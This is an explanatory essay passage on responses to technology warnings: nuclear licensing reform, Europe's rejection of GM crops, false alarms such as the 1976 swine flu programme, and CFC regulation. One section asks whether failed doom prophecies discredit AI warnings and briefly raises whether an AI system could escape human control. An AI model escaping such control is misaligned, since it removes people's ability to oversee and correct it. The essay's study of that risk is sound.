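Many governments now want more nuclear power. More than 20 countries pledged in 2023 to work towards tripling the world's capacity by 2050, and Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025. Even at Three Mile Island, the owner of the undamaged reactor, which ran until 2019, agreed in 2024 to restart it and sell the power to Microsoft.

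In May 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to license reactors faster (Executive Order 14300). The agency's first major change to its reactor rules under the order lets companies support their applications with test data from government demonstration reactors, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Another rule, from October 2026, is meant to settle the simplest licensing disputes in about six months. The NRC has also proposed a 553-page overhaul of licensing, which Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, describes as possibly the most consequential in a generation.

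The most disputed proposal would end a 50-year-old requirement that American plants and hospitals keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", even when it is already below the legal limit. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, reports that the NRC would instead require stricter measures as doses approach the limits, which would not change. The agency says the limits are already well below levels associated with health effects. The concern is that doses could gradually rise once companies no longer have to keep reducing them. In August the NRC was still preparing the final version.

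Faster licensing does not necessarily mean regulators are complacent. The Kemeny Commission itself warned that too many rules could make plants less safe, and American reactors have a much better record than they had in 1979. But that record is weak evidence about new types of reactor, because it comes from large, familiar ones with decades of operating experience. Many of the companies the new rules are meant to help are developing smaller reactors of new types.

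In November 2026 the NRC also narrowed the work of its independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to new designs and significant safety issues, as Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports. This could give the committee more time for unfamiliar risks, provided someone recognises which issues are significant. Before the Three Mile Island accident, the committee had received the Tennessee Valley Authority engineer's analysis of rising water levels and falling pressure, but no warning reached the utilities.

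## Why did Europe turn against genetically modified crops?

Many Europeans saw no benefit in genetically modified (GM) crops and did not trust the companies and officials who called them safe. Campaigners and newspapers turned that unease into a crisis in the late 1990s, and supermarkets dropped GM food. Some early caution was reasonable because questions about labelling and wildlife were still open. National bans became harder to defend as reassuring safety studies accumulated.

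### The first shipments

The main early GM crops were designed for farmers. Monsanto, an American company, gave soya a bacterial gene that let it survive the weedkiller glyphosate. Other firms gave maize a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), so the plant made its own insecticide. Shoppers who ate either crop noticed no difference.

The crops arrived at a bad time. For years British officials had insisted that beef was safe despite an epidemic of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease". In March 1996 the health secretary announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* notes that he still called the remaining risk from beef "extremely small". It also describes an earlier scandal in which hospitals in several countries gave patients blood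 contaminated with HIV and courts convicted some of the officials responsible.

About two weeks after the BSE announcement, the European Commission authorised imports of Monsanto's soya. The first shipments came in November 1996, with GM and ordinary beans mixed together, so shoppers could not choose between them. Greenpeace launched a Europe-wide campaign, and the French newspaper *Libération* warned its readers of "mad soya" (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe*, 2001).

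In December the Commission decided to approve a Bt maize called Bt176, although France had been the only country prepared to vote for it. Austria, Luxembourg and Italy soon banned it, and France refused to let its farmers grow it. A new French government allowed cultivation in November 1997, but a court suspended the permission ten months later. Marris and colleagues think these contradictory decisions did much to start the French controversy.

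Britain was calmer at first. Two supermarket chains stocked a clearly labelled paste made from GM tomatoes, which was cheaper than ordinary tomato paste and sold well.

### A potato, a butterfly and the supermarkets

In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist at a Scottish research institute, suggested on British television that experimental GM potatoes, which were not on sale, had harmed rats. His institute suspended him. At an event that Greenpeace helped to stage in February 1999, a group of scientists protested against his treatment. Alarming headlines peaked over ten days that month, according to Birks (2000) in *GM Foods*.

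The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, had six independent reviewers examine the experiment. *Advocacy Science* recounts that the Society found no convincing evidence of harm, because the work had technical limitations and the statistical tests were wrong. Pusztai declined to supply further data, saying they were internal documents. The Society published its verdict in June, four months after the headlines. By July three major supermarket chains had received a flood of calls from customers and withdrawn everything containing GM ingredients. Most British food retailers followed.

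In May 1999 John Losey and colleagues at Cornell University in the United States raised another alarm when they reported in *Nature* that Bt maize pollen could kill monarch butterfly caterpillars. Within four days, 44 percent of the caterpillars fed leaves dusted with the pollen had died, while all those fed leaves without Bt pollen survived. The experiment did not show how much of the pollen caterpillars would eat outdoors.

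Larger field studies published in 2001 found that pollen from the main commercial varieties posed a negligible risk. The exception was Bt176, whose pollen was far more toxic, but American farmers planted little of it and its makers soon withdrew it. A 2004 study estimated that long exposure to Bt pollen would kill about 24 percent of exposed caterpillars, but that only 2.4 percent of the population would be exposed, so about 0.6 percent of all monarchs would die (0.24 × 0.024).

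The European Union (EU) approved no new GM products between April 1998 and May 2004. In June 1999 France, Italy, Greece, Denmark and Luxembourg declared they would block approvals until there were stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The de facto moratorium ended when the Commission approved imports of a Bt sweetcorn, after new rules had taken effect.

### Why the same crops spread in the United States

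By about 2000, American farmers were using GM seed for more than half of their soya, a quarter of their maize and over 70 percent of their cotton, according to *More than a Food Fight* in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Raeburn (2013) dates the start of American public concern to May 1999, when the crops were already in a great deal of processed food.

American regulators also had a failure in 2000. Campaigners had taco shells tested and found StarLink, a Bt maize that regulators had approved only for animal feed because its protein was slow to digest and might cause allergies. Companies recalled hundreds of products. Government scientists tested people who had reported allergic reactions and found no evidence that StarLink had caused them. StarLink's maker withdrew the variety, but farmers went on planting other GM crops.

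Trust may explain part of the difference between Europe and the United States. Researchers surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 17 European countries in 1996 and compared the results with an American survey from 1997. The psychologist George Gaskell told The Irish Times, in *Americans are `more positive' about GM foods than Europeans*, that Europeans were already more anxious about GM food and "less trusting of the regulatory procedures". The United States had no recent food scandal like BSE.

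The United States also had more to lose from a ban than Europe did. Just Food cites estimates of about 1,300 American biotechnology companies with 153,000 employees in the late 1990s, compared with 485 companies and 39,000 employees in the EU. European farmers grew almost no GM crops, so few people lost their livelihoods when the crops were banned.

Americans' calm about GM food may have reflected inattention rather than approval. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* argues that Americans don't think about GM foods at all and that "they are just eating them". Some told interviewers that they carefully avoided GM food, which would have been very difficult.

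### What Europeans objected to

Many scientists and officials assumed that the public overestimated the risks and needed better information. Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004), in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, tested this with the 1999 Eurobarometer, an EU opinion survey of about 1,000 people in each of 17 countries. They sorted respondents by whether they thought GM food would benefit many people and whether they considered it risky for future generations.

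| Group | Sees benefits | Sees risks | Share of sample | Would encourage GM food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | Yes | No | 14% | 81% |
| Trade-off | Yes | Yes | 18% | 52% |
| Sceptical | No | Yes | 62% | At most 17% |
| Uninterested | No | No | 6% | Not reported |

If a campaign convinced everyone in the trade-off group that GM food was safe, and they became as favourable as the relaxed group, overall support would rise by only about 5 percentage points (0.18 × 29). If the sceptics instead came to see benefits and became as favourable as the trade-off group, support would rise by at least 22 points (0.62 × 35).

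The calculation assumes that beliefs about benefits cause support, but people may also deny that a product is useful because they dislike it. Gaskell and colleagues acknowledge research showing that feelings can shape beliefs about risk in this way. Still, the success of the cheap tomato paste fits their explanation, as does the support for medical biotechnology that *Biotechnology and the European public* found in the same survey.

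For the PABE project, Marris and colleagues held 55 focus group sessions on genetically modified crops with 432 people in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain from September 1998 to October 1999. Few participants knew much genetics, but most of their concerns did not rest on mistakes about it. They asked who would benefit, who had made the decision, whether regulators could stand up to large companies, and who would be responsible if something went wrong.

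Participants relied mainly on institutions' past behavior for answers. They regarded BSE as typical and expected officials to handle GM crops the same way. They did not demand zero risk, and they assumed that scientists could not foresee everything. They became suspicious when officials denied any uncertainty. This fits the later experiments in which giving a range around a number barely reduced trust in its source.

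Focus groups can show which arguments people use, but not how many people hold them. In the PABE focus groups, participants in Catalonia made much the same arguments as those in Britain, but Spain had little public controversy, and its farmers began growing Bt maize in the late 1990s. Distrust alone therefore cannot explain why Britain and France rejected the crops.

### Campaigns, trade and ignorance

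Campaigning partly explains why Europe turned against GM crops. British participants used the same arguments before and after the headlines of February 1999, so newspapers were probably not the source of those arguments. But surveys found that opposition grew between 1996 and late 1999, and campaigners clearly influenced companies. Greenpeace published a blacklist of food brands in France, and German supermarkets rejected GM products after hearing that foreign chains had done so. Shops lost little by dropping GM ingredients but risked a boycott if they kept them, so a determined minority could decide what everyone else could buy.

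The news coverage also narrowed the argument. Li (2006), in a thesis on British newspapers, found that most stories treated GM food as a question of risk that scientists could settle. This framing left out whether regulators deserved trust, which the Royal Society could not settle by answering a question about rats.

Some Americans suspected protectionism. *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'*, in The Wilson Quarterly, warned that Europe could use precaution as a trade barrier, and reported that about a third of the United States' $46 billion in food exports came from GM seed. The economists Kym Anderson and Lee Ann Jackson argued in 2003 that strict rules suited European farmers, who expected to gain less from the crops than their American competitors. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that the EU had caused "undue delay" in approvals.

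Trade interests may explain why European governments were in no hurry to end the moratorium, but they explain less about the supermarkets, which had no farms to protect. Europeans rejected GM crops most firmly where they could easily do without them, and Europe went on importing millions of tonnes of GM soya for animal feed because its livestock farmers depended on it.

A third explanation is that opponents are poorly informed. In 2019 the psychologist Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that, in surveys in the United States, France and Germany, the more strongly people opposed GM food, the more they thought they knew about it and the lower they scored on a general science quiz. Robinson (2019), writing for the campaign site GMWatch, disputes that the evidence supports this view of critics.

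Fernbach's result is a correlation found 20 years after the controversy, and it is strongest for extreme opponents, so it does little to explain why ordinary shoppers were uneasy in 1999. A science quiz also doesn't test what people know about regulators. GMWatch's *CropGen report highlights absence of evidence on food safety* (2001) reports that the 2001 Eurobarometer found better-informed people were no more favourable to GM organisms. Almost 95 percent of respondents wanted the right to choose.

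Survey wording can exaggerate opposition too. In a later Eurobarometer, which Hellemans reports in *Consumer Fear Cancels European GM Research*, 79 percent of people in the EU's newer member countries thought GM food should be introduced only if proven safe. Many supporters of GM food would agree. *Public perception of plant gene technologies worldwide* cites surveys in which reluctance about GM food fell from 86 percent in 1999 to 60 percent in 2019, but the surveys asked different questions, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

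### What later safety research found

Major scientific academies now accept that food from approved GM crops is as safe as other food, according to *The state of the ‘GMO’ debate*. In 2016 the US National Academies reviewed hundreds of studies and compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten GM food for 20 years, with those in western Europe, where they had eaten much less. They found no differences that suggested GM food was causing disease. The comparison could have missed a small effect, but not a large one.

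The best-known contrary study, published by the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues in 2012, linked a GM maize to tumours in rats. Scientific American's *Study Linking Genetically Modified Corn to Rat Tumors Is Retracted* reports that the journal found no fraud but retracted the paper because of the small number of rats and the type used. An EU-funded team later fed the same kind of maize to rats for two years and found no harm. Some critics still reject the consensus, and *Agricultural GMOs and their associated pesticides* objects to calling their work misinformation.

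The evidence on wildlife is less reassuring. In 1998 English Nature, the government's conservation adviser, asked for a delay in commercial planting because of environmental concerns. The British government and the industry then agreed to wait while researchers ran large trials. The researchers split each of more than 200 fields in half, grew an ordinary crop on one side and a crop modified to tolerate a particular weedkiller on the other, and counted the weeds and insects.

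The first results, in October 2003, differed by crop. The GM halves of the beet and spring oilseed rape fields had fewer weeds, weed seeds and butterflies. The GM maize was better for wildlife than ordinary maize, partly because farmers treated ordinary maize with atrazine, a harsh weedkiller that the EU was about to ban. A further analysis suggested that GM maize would keep a smaller advantage without atrazine. In 2004 the government rejected the beet and oilseed rape and allowed the maize with conditions, but the maize's maker abandoned it within weeks.

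The trials, which cost about £6 million, are the clearest example of a proportionate safeguard in the European dispute. They tested a specific concern, and the government made a separate decision for each crop. They also showed that the harm came from the weedkillers farmers used with the crops, not from the added genes. Weedkiller may also have contributed to the decline of monarch butterflies. Their caterpillars eat only milkweed, and glyphosate removed much of it from American fields, though scientists disagree about how much of the decline this explains.

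### What the rejection cost

*Exploring Factors Affecting the Acceptance of Genetically Edited Food Among Youth* cites an analysis of 147 studies in which GM crops raised yields by 22 percent on average, cut pesticide use by 37 percent and raised farmers' profits by 68 percent. Europe would probably have gained less, because the increases were largest in developing countries, where farmers had fewer other ways to control pests. A study of Bt maize in Spain found yield gains from roughly zero to 12 percent, depending on the region.

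The most bitter argument about the harm from delaying GM crops concerns Golden Rice. In 2000 European scientists announced a rice that makes beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many young children in poor countries. In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that a decade of delay, which they blamed on opposition to GM crops, had deprived India of at least 1.4 million years of healthy life.

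That estimate assumes the rice was ready in 2002. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and researchers did not report a much richer one until 2005. In field trials years later, one of the leading varieties still yielded less than ordinary rice, so breeders had more work to do regardless of the campaigns. Strict regulation and vandalised trials slowed them down, but nobody has shown how much of the delay was due to opposition.

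Supporters also damaged their own case. A study of Chinese children showed that Golden Rice was a good source of vitamin A, but the journal retracted the paper on ethical grounds. Food Politics' *Retraction of the Golden Rice paper* (2015) calls this a "highly embarrassing uproar". The Philippines approved Golden Rice for planting in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024.

Europe's example also influenced Africa. In 2002, when drought left more than two million Zambians short of food, President Levy Mwanawasa refused American maize because some of it was GM, and called it "poison". His government also feared that farmers would plant the grain and lose export sales in Europe. Zimbabwe and Mozambique accepted the maize once it was milled and could not be planted, but Zambia refused even that. Aid agencies found other food for many people, and nobody has a reliable count of deaths caused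 by the refusal. Milling was a cheap way to protect exports, so the refusal is hard to defend even on the evidence available in 2002.

### Gene editing and the law in 2026

After 2004 the EU approved many GM crops for import but hardly any for planting. Since 2015 member governments have been able to ban cultivation without scientific evidence of harm, and more than half have done so. European farmers grow only one GM crop commercially, a Bt maize, mostly in Spain.

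Newer gene-editing techniques reopened the dispute. They change DNA at a chosen place, often without adding any from another species. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the GM rules covered edited organisms. The EU adopted separate rules for edited plants on 17 June 2026. According to the European Commission, these apply from 17 July 2028, and the old rules remain in force until then.

The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes two categories:

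- Category 1 covers plants with limited changes that could also have come from conventional breeding. These plants escape most GM rules, but the law requires labels on the seed and an entry in a public database.
- Category 2 covers plants with larger or more complex changes. They still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and labels on food, and governments can ban their cultivation.

A plant that tolerates weedkillers or makes a known insecticide always goes into category 2, however small the edit. The British trials support caution about weedkiller tolerance because the weedkillers harmed wildlife. The monarch research gives less reason for caution about plants that make insecticide, since most Bt maize did little harm to butterflies.

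Organic farmers may not use plants from either category. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, list this as one of the law's remaining limits, along with the lack of a similar route for edited farm animals and microbes. Opponents, who think the law goes too far, include Slovakia and a group of German organic plant breeders, and both have challenged it in the EU's courts, as GMWatch reports in *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. The Austrian organic farmers' association BIO AUSTRIA (2026) supports Slovakia's case, arguing that the law violates the precautionary principle and restricts freedom of choice.

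The complaint about choice resembles what people told the PABE researchers. They wanted labels partly to avoid possible health risks, but also to let them boycott companies, to make any harm traceable, and to have producers show they had nothing to hide. Under the new law, food from category 1 plants doesn't need a label. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) gives low-gluten wheat as an example. Shoppers may well see the benefit of that, but they won't necessarily know whether an ordinary loaf contains edited wheat.

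## Does a disaster that never comes weaken the next warning?

False alarms can make people respond less to later warnings, but studies disagree about how often this happens, and some find no effect. A false alarm can also damage the reputation of the agency that raised it, as happened after the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people in 1976 against a flu that never spread. Politicians have a more reliable reason to neglect prevention, since American voters have rewarded presidents for disaster relief but not for disaster preparation.

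### Why a quiet outcome proves so little

The preparedness paradox arises because a safeguard that worked and a safeguard nobody needed have the same visible result. A more effective safeguard makes the absence of a disaster weaker evidence that there was no danger. Suppose engineers think a fault is equally likely to be disastrous or harmless, and they install a safeguard that would prevent the disaster nine times in ten. If no disaster follows, the chance that the fault was dangerous falls only from 50 to 47 percent (0.45 ÷ 0.95). Without the safeguard, the same outcome would have proved the fault harmless.

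Other evidence can help to separate the two cases:

- Faults found during repair: test records could have settled much of the dispute over the year 2000 problem, but few organisations published them.
- Near misses: the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 exposed the weakness that wrecked Three Mile Island 18 months later. But near misses can also reassure people. In experiments by Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and colleagues, people who learned that past storms had spared a house were less inclined to insure it, unless the description stressed how close the damage had come.
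- Places without the safeguard: after a scare about the whooping cough vaccine in the 1970s, the share of British children who received it fell from about 80 percent to about 30 percent. More than 100,000 cases followed in the epidemic of 1977 to 1979.
- Models of a world without action: in 2009 the NASA scientist Paul Newman and colleagues simulated the atmosphere with CFC production growing by 3 percent a year. By 2065 two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone.

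Comparisons between places are usually more convincing than models, because a model's result depends on its assumptions. For example, CFC production might have grown more slowly than 3 percent a year even without a treaty. But if a danger would affect the whole world at once, there may be no unprotected place to compare.

### Do people stop listening after false alarms?

Tornado warnings are a good test because forecasters issue thousands of them and about three-quarters are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, similar tornadoes killed 12 to 29 percent more people and injured 14 to 32 percent more. The likely reason is that fewer people took shelter, but the study did not measure how people responded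 to warnings.

If forecasters issued fewer warnings to reduce false alarms, they would miss more tornadoes. Simmons and Sutter estimated that the harm from those missed tornadoes would roughly cancel the benefit of fewer false alarms.

Surveys have produced weaker or contrary results. In a 2019 study of 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto found that a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people said they took shelter, or what they thought the rate was. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter questioned coastal residents of the Carolinas after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that earlier false alarms had little influence on whether they evacuated. People may misreport what they do in an emergency, so these surveys don't refute the casualty figures. But they are evidence against the idea that one or two false alarms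 are enough to make people ignore the next warning.

In an experiment published in 2015 by the psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, volunteers decided each night whether to pay for salting a town's roads or risk a large penalty if the roads froze. They followed the advice they were given less often when it had produced many false alarms, though slightly reducing the false alarms made no clear difference. Telling them the probability of freezing improved both their decisions and their trust in the forecast, so including probabilities in warnings may be a partial remedy.

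Heeding a tornado warning takes most people a few minutes in a basement, and people in the region regularly see real tornadoes. Heeding a warning about new technology takes much more, and people have far fewer chances to learn how reliable the source is. One conspicuous error could therefore matter more, but none of these studies tested that.

### Voters pay for relief, not prevention

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with the results of five presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004, in over 3,000 American counties. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points there. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on the vote. The government's spending matched these incentives, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief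 and $195 million on preparedness from 1985 to 2004.

Spending on preparedness nevertheless saved more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1 percent more, or $6.7 million, reduced damage over the next election cycle by about $49.4 million. That is about $7 saved for each dollar spent, or about $15 when they included later years. The estimate is uncertain, with a margin of error for the first cycle that runs from about $2 to $13. It is also an average, so the next dollar would save less if governments had already paid for the most useful projects.

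Healy and Malhotra also found that voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops. Relief that benefited a whole community, such as clearing debris, earned no votes even though anyone could see it. Voters' inability to see the damage that prevention avoided (the preparedness paradox) is therefore at most part of the explanation, and a preference for direct payments may matter more.

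A 2022 study by Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor reached a more hopeful conclusion. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators underestimate public support for prevention and could win votes by offering it. Both findings can be true, because people can favour flood defences when asked about them and still not think of them when they vote.

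### The flu that stayed at Fort Dix

In January 1976 a new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. One soldier died, 12 others fell ill and blood tests suggested that up to 500 had caught it. The virus resembled the one then thought to have caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Few people under 50 had any immunity to it. Scientists found no spread beyond the base.

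*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs what happened next from files and interviews. On 10 March an expert committee advising the Center for Disease Control (CDC) agreed that a pandemic was possible. Most members privately put the chance between 2 and 20 percent, but none said so at the meeting. The warning became more alarming as it moved up through the government. David Sencer, the CDC's director, wrote in a memo of a "strong possibility" that swine flu would spread widely. Two days after he finished it, the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".

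President Gerald Ford announced on 24 March that the government would vaccinate everyone, and Congress provided $135 million. Manufacturers needed a quick decision because they grew the vaccine in eggs and were about to lose their egg supply, but that deadline applied only to making the vaccine. Russell Alexander, a committee member, had asked what evidence would lead them to stockpile it instead of injecting it, and nobody answered. Sencer's staff had already rejected stockpiling because they believed air travel would spread the virus faster than clinics could vaccinate people.

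A rough calculation illustrates a possible answer. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 50,000 Americans and vaccinating everyone would have saved half of them. If the chance of a pandemic was 2 percent, the programme would save 500 lives on average (0.02 × 25,000), at a cost of $270,000 each, so preparing for it was reasonable. Suppose also that the vaccine kills one person in 2 million, the rate officials later estimated. Vaccinating 200 million people would then kill about 100, so the injections would kill more people than they saved on average once the chance of a pandemic fell below 0.4 percent (100 ÷ 25,000). Officials did not know about that risk in March, but they could have agreed to repeat the calculation as evidence came in.

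Neustadt and Fineberg propose a simpler rule in their closing chapter, *Reflections*. The government could have made the vaccine and planned the clinics, then waited for a second outbreak before injecting anyone. The risk was that the vaccine would come too late for the first places the virus reached.

Vaccinations began on 1 October. Within two weeks three elderly people in Pittsburgh died after getting their shots, apparently by coincidence, and ten states or local authorities temporarily suspended the programme. In November doctors began reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis, among vaccinated people. The review *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the increase at about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which would mean 400 or more in total. Officials stopped the programme on 16 December.

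Vaccination does not explain why the swine flu pandemic never came. Delaware had vaccinated about 80 percent of its adults and New York City only about 10 percent, yet neither had an epidemic, and neither did other countries. That autumn, investigators found only one case in the United States that they could not trace directly to pigs. Hansen and Tickner could therefore count swine flu among their four real false alarms.

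Stopping the programme also held back much of the vaccine against an ordinary flu strain, because it had been mixed with the swine flu vaccine. Elderly people therefore couldn't get it when that strain broke out in a Miami nursing home in January 1977. The new health secretary, Joseph Califano, held a public, televised meeting of experts and then released the mixed vaccine for people at high risk. Newspapers that had ridiculed the original programme praised this decision.

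### What the false alarm did to trust

Historians quoted by UPI (2009) say the episode caused a lasting public backlash against mass vaccination. Neustadt and Fineberg, writing two years after the event, thought the effect on the public was small but admitted that nobody had good information. They saw more damage among journalists, doctors and politicians, who had regarded the CDC as one of the few federal agencies above suspicion. They predicted that the CDC would be accused of crying wolf the next time it made an ambitious proposal for preventing disease.

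Better measurements exist for the 2009 flu pandemic, which was real but milder than expected. Bangerter, Krings and colleagues (2012), in *Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions Relative to the 2009 H1N1 Pandemic*, surveyed 602 Swiss people in spring 2009 and again a year later. Trust fell in seven of the eight institutions, with some of the largest falls for the World Health Organization and drug companies. The study had no comparison group, so other events could have contributed. People may also have been reacting to the vaccination campaign or the news coverage rather than to the mildness of the disease.

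Sencer still defended the decision 30 years later. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), he and Millar argue that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. They call the cost of an unnecessary campaign minimal, but this leaves out any loss of trust, which could lead to deaths in a later epidemic. They also concede that announcing the programme as a presidential initiative made it harder to change or stop.

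### Do failed prophecies discredit warnings about AI?

Critics of AI warnings often point to earlier predictions of doom. In *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, Bailey (2023) gives four examples. In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at three to one against humanity surviving the century. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s. In 1970 S. Dillon Ripley of the Smithsonian Institution expected 75 percent of animal species to be extinct by 2000. The geologist Colin Campbell warned in 2002 that declining oil production could lead to war and starvation.

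Four warnings chosen because they proved wrong can't show how often such warnings are wrong. Anyone could also list warnings that proved right, such as those about asbestos and leaded petrol, and most of the health warnings that Mazur studied proved valid.

A more careful version of the argument is about how forecasts are made. Ehrlich and Campbell each extended a trend and underestimated how people would adapt, by breeding better crops or finding new ways to extract oil. Alarming forecasts also attract attention whether or not they are sound. Scepticism is therefore reasonable when a forecast rests on a long chain of reasoning with little direct evidence, as some warnings about AI do. Bailey adds that people learn about new technology mostly by trial and error, so rules written before anyone has seen the failures are likely to be bad.

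One reply is that nobody could live to see a prediction of human extinction come true. If there were 20 independent warnings of extinction, each with a 5 percent chance of being right, humanity would have a 36 percent chance of surviving them all (0.95 to the 20th power). The survivors would see 20 failed predictions, just as they would if there had never been any danger. Some philosophers conclude that survivors can learn nothing from this record. Others, including Teruji Thomas, deny that the record is biased in this way. Survival is 2.8 times as likely if there was no danger (1 ÷ 0.36), so on their view it is some evidence of safety, though far too little to rule out a 5 percent risk.

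This reply applies only to predictions of disasters that would leave no witnesses. Many people would have been alive to confirm the famines and extinctions that Ehrlich and Ripley predicted, so those failed predictions do count against the methods used to make them.

Another reply is that some predictions failed because people listened. This is true of the warning about CFCs, for which there is a treaty, a known chemical mechanism and a measured fall in emissions. It may be partly true of Russell's warning, since governments took steps to reduce the risk of nuclear war, but nobody can say how much those steps helped. It is a poor defence of Ehrlich, who said that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over" when plant breeders were already raising yields. Without evidence of what people did and how it helped, this reply could excuse any failed prediction.

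The most important reply is that each hazard has its own evidence. Ehrlich's mistake about harvests is almost no evidence about whether an AI system can escape human control. Researchers can investigate that by testing AI systems. Bailey does discuss such evidence, noting that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, could reason only when someone prompted it. That was relevant, but researchers have to check whether it holds for each new model. Whether trial and error works also depends on the hazard, because people have to notice the errors and survive them.

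## Which features separate safeguards from backlash and neglect?

The warnings that led to safeguards mostly recommended something specific that the people in charge could manage, but that was not always enough. The 1977 memo about the stuck valve at Davis-Besse recommended little more than a page of instructions, and operators still had not received them when the same fault wrecked a reactor at Three Mile Island. Warnings also led to safeguards more often when somebody would have to answer for ignoring them, when people trusted the institutions involved, and when new evidence could change the rules. Neither a frightening tone nor scientific certainty reliably separated good responses from bad ones.

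### Five cases side by side

| | Recombinant DNA | CFCs | Year 2000 problem | Nuclear power | GM crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who warned | Biologists in the field | Two chemists, later environmental groups | Programmers and consultants | Outside critics, and some engineers in the industry | Campaigners and a few scientists |
| Mechanism of harm | Specific but untested | Specific, with laboratory support | Exact | Exact in some memos, broad in public debate | Mostly vague, but specific for wildlife |
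| Fix and its cost | Containment, at moderate cost | Cheap for sprays, expensive for refrigeration | Repairs, for a small share of revenue | Cheap for some faults, expensive for whole plants | Labels and field trials, at modest cost |
| Who paid for acting | Biologists and their funders | Producers and many customers | Owners of the systems | Utilities and their customers | Seed companies and some farmers |
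| Who gained from acting | Laboratory workers and neighbours | Everyone, and makers of substitutes | Owners and consultants | Neighbours of the plants, and rival fuels | Worried shoppers, and farmers with foreign rivals |
| Deadline | Only for the moratorium | None | 1 January 2000 | None | None |
| Visible harm | None | None before 1985 | Small early faults | Three major accidents | None from eating the crops |
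| Request | A short pause, then containment | No CFC sprays, later a production limit | Repairs by the date | Anything from better instructions to closure | Anything from labels to a ban |
| Who decided | Scientists, the NIH and some cities | Shoppers and regulators, then governments | Managers, under pressure from auditors | Utilities, regulators, courts and voters | Supermarkets and governments |
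| Outcome | Safeguards, later relaxed | Safeguards, after a seven-year stall | Safeguards, some of them excessive | Safeguards, backlash and neglect | Backlash in Europe, with some safeguards |

The table has nine features and only five cases, so it can't show which features mattered. If each feature were decided by a coin toss, a given feature would match all five yes-or-no outcomes one time in 32, and at least one of the nine would do so about 25 percent of the time. Comparisons in which most things stayed the same are better evidence, although anyone who already knows the results can choose pairs that fit their explanation.

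### One gas in two products

The cleanest comparison is between spray cans and refrigerators in the United States from 1974 to 1985. Both contained CFCs. Shoppers cut their demand for sprays by more than half, and according to Sunstein the 1978 ban reduced production by nearly 95 percent, while refrigerators and air conditioners kept using CFCs. The chemicals did the same damage whichever product they came from, so the scientific evidence applied equally to both uses and can't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is the price of the alternatives, though it also helped that shoppers could give up hairspray without waiting for a regulator.

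A fix does not always have to be ready in advance. Regulation can produce one, at least where engineers already have promising candidates, as DuPont's did for CFC substitutes. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, points out that DuPont resumed its search for substitutes only in 1986, when international limits had become likely. Two years later, companies were announcing competitively priced substitutes for electronics and food packaging. By the mid-1990s, an American tax had roughly tripled the price of many ozone-destroying chemicals, which made even expensive substitutes worth buying.

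Comparing the years before and after the discovery of the ozone hole gives less clear evidence. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after British scientists reported the hole, following years of stalemate. But the United States had begun pressing for international limits in 1983, apparently because the Environmental Protection Agency had a new head, so the hole probably sped up an existing effort. Since Americans had given up aerosol sprays before any damage was visible, visible harm seems to matter more when the proposed safeguard is expensive.

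### Why Europe kept its sprays

European governments had the same evidence about CFCs in the 1970s, and spray makers there could have used the same cheap alternatives, but most of these governments settled for voluntary codes. Sunstein attributes this partly to companies with a stake in the outcome. CFC exports earned Britain foreign currency, and the producer ICI had great influence on the British government. As late as 1985, European officials accused the Americans of "scare-mongering". A request can therefore fail because a powerful producer would lose by it, even when the people who use the product can afford to comply. The European public was also less interested than the American public, and it is hard to tell how much each factor contributed.

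The American position was convenient too. When the United States asked other countries to ban CFC sprays in 1983, it had already banned them at home, so the ban would have cost it almost nothing more.

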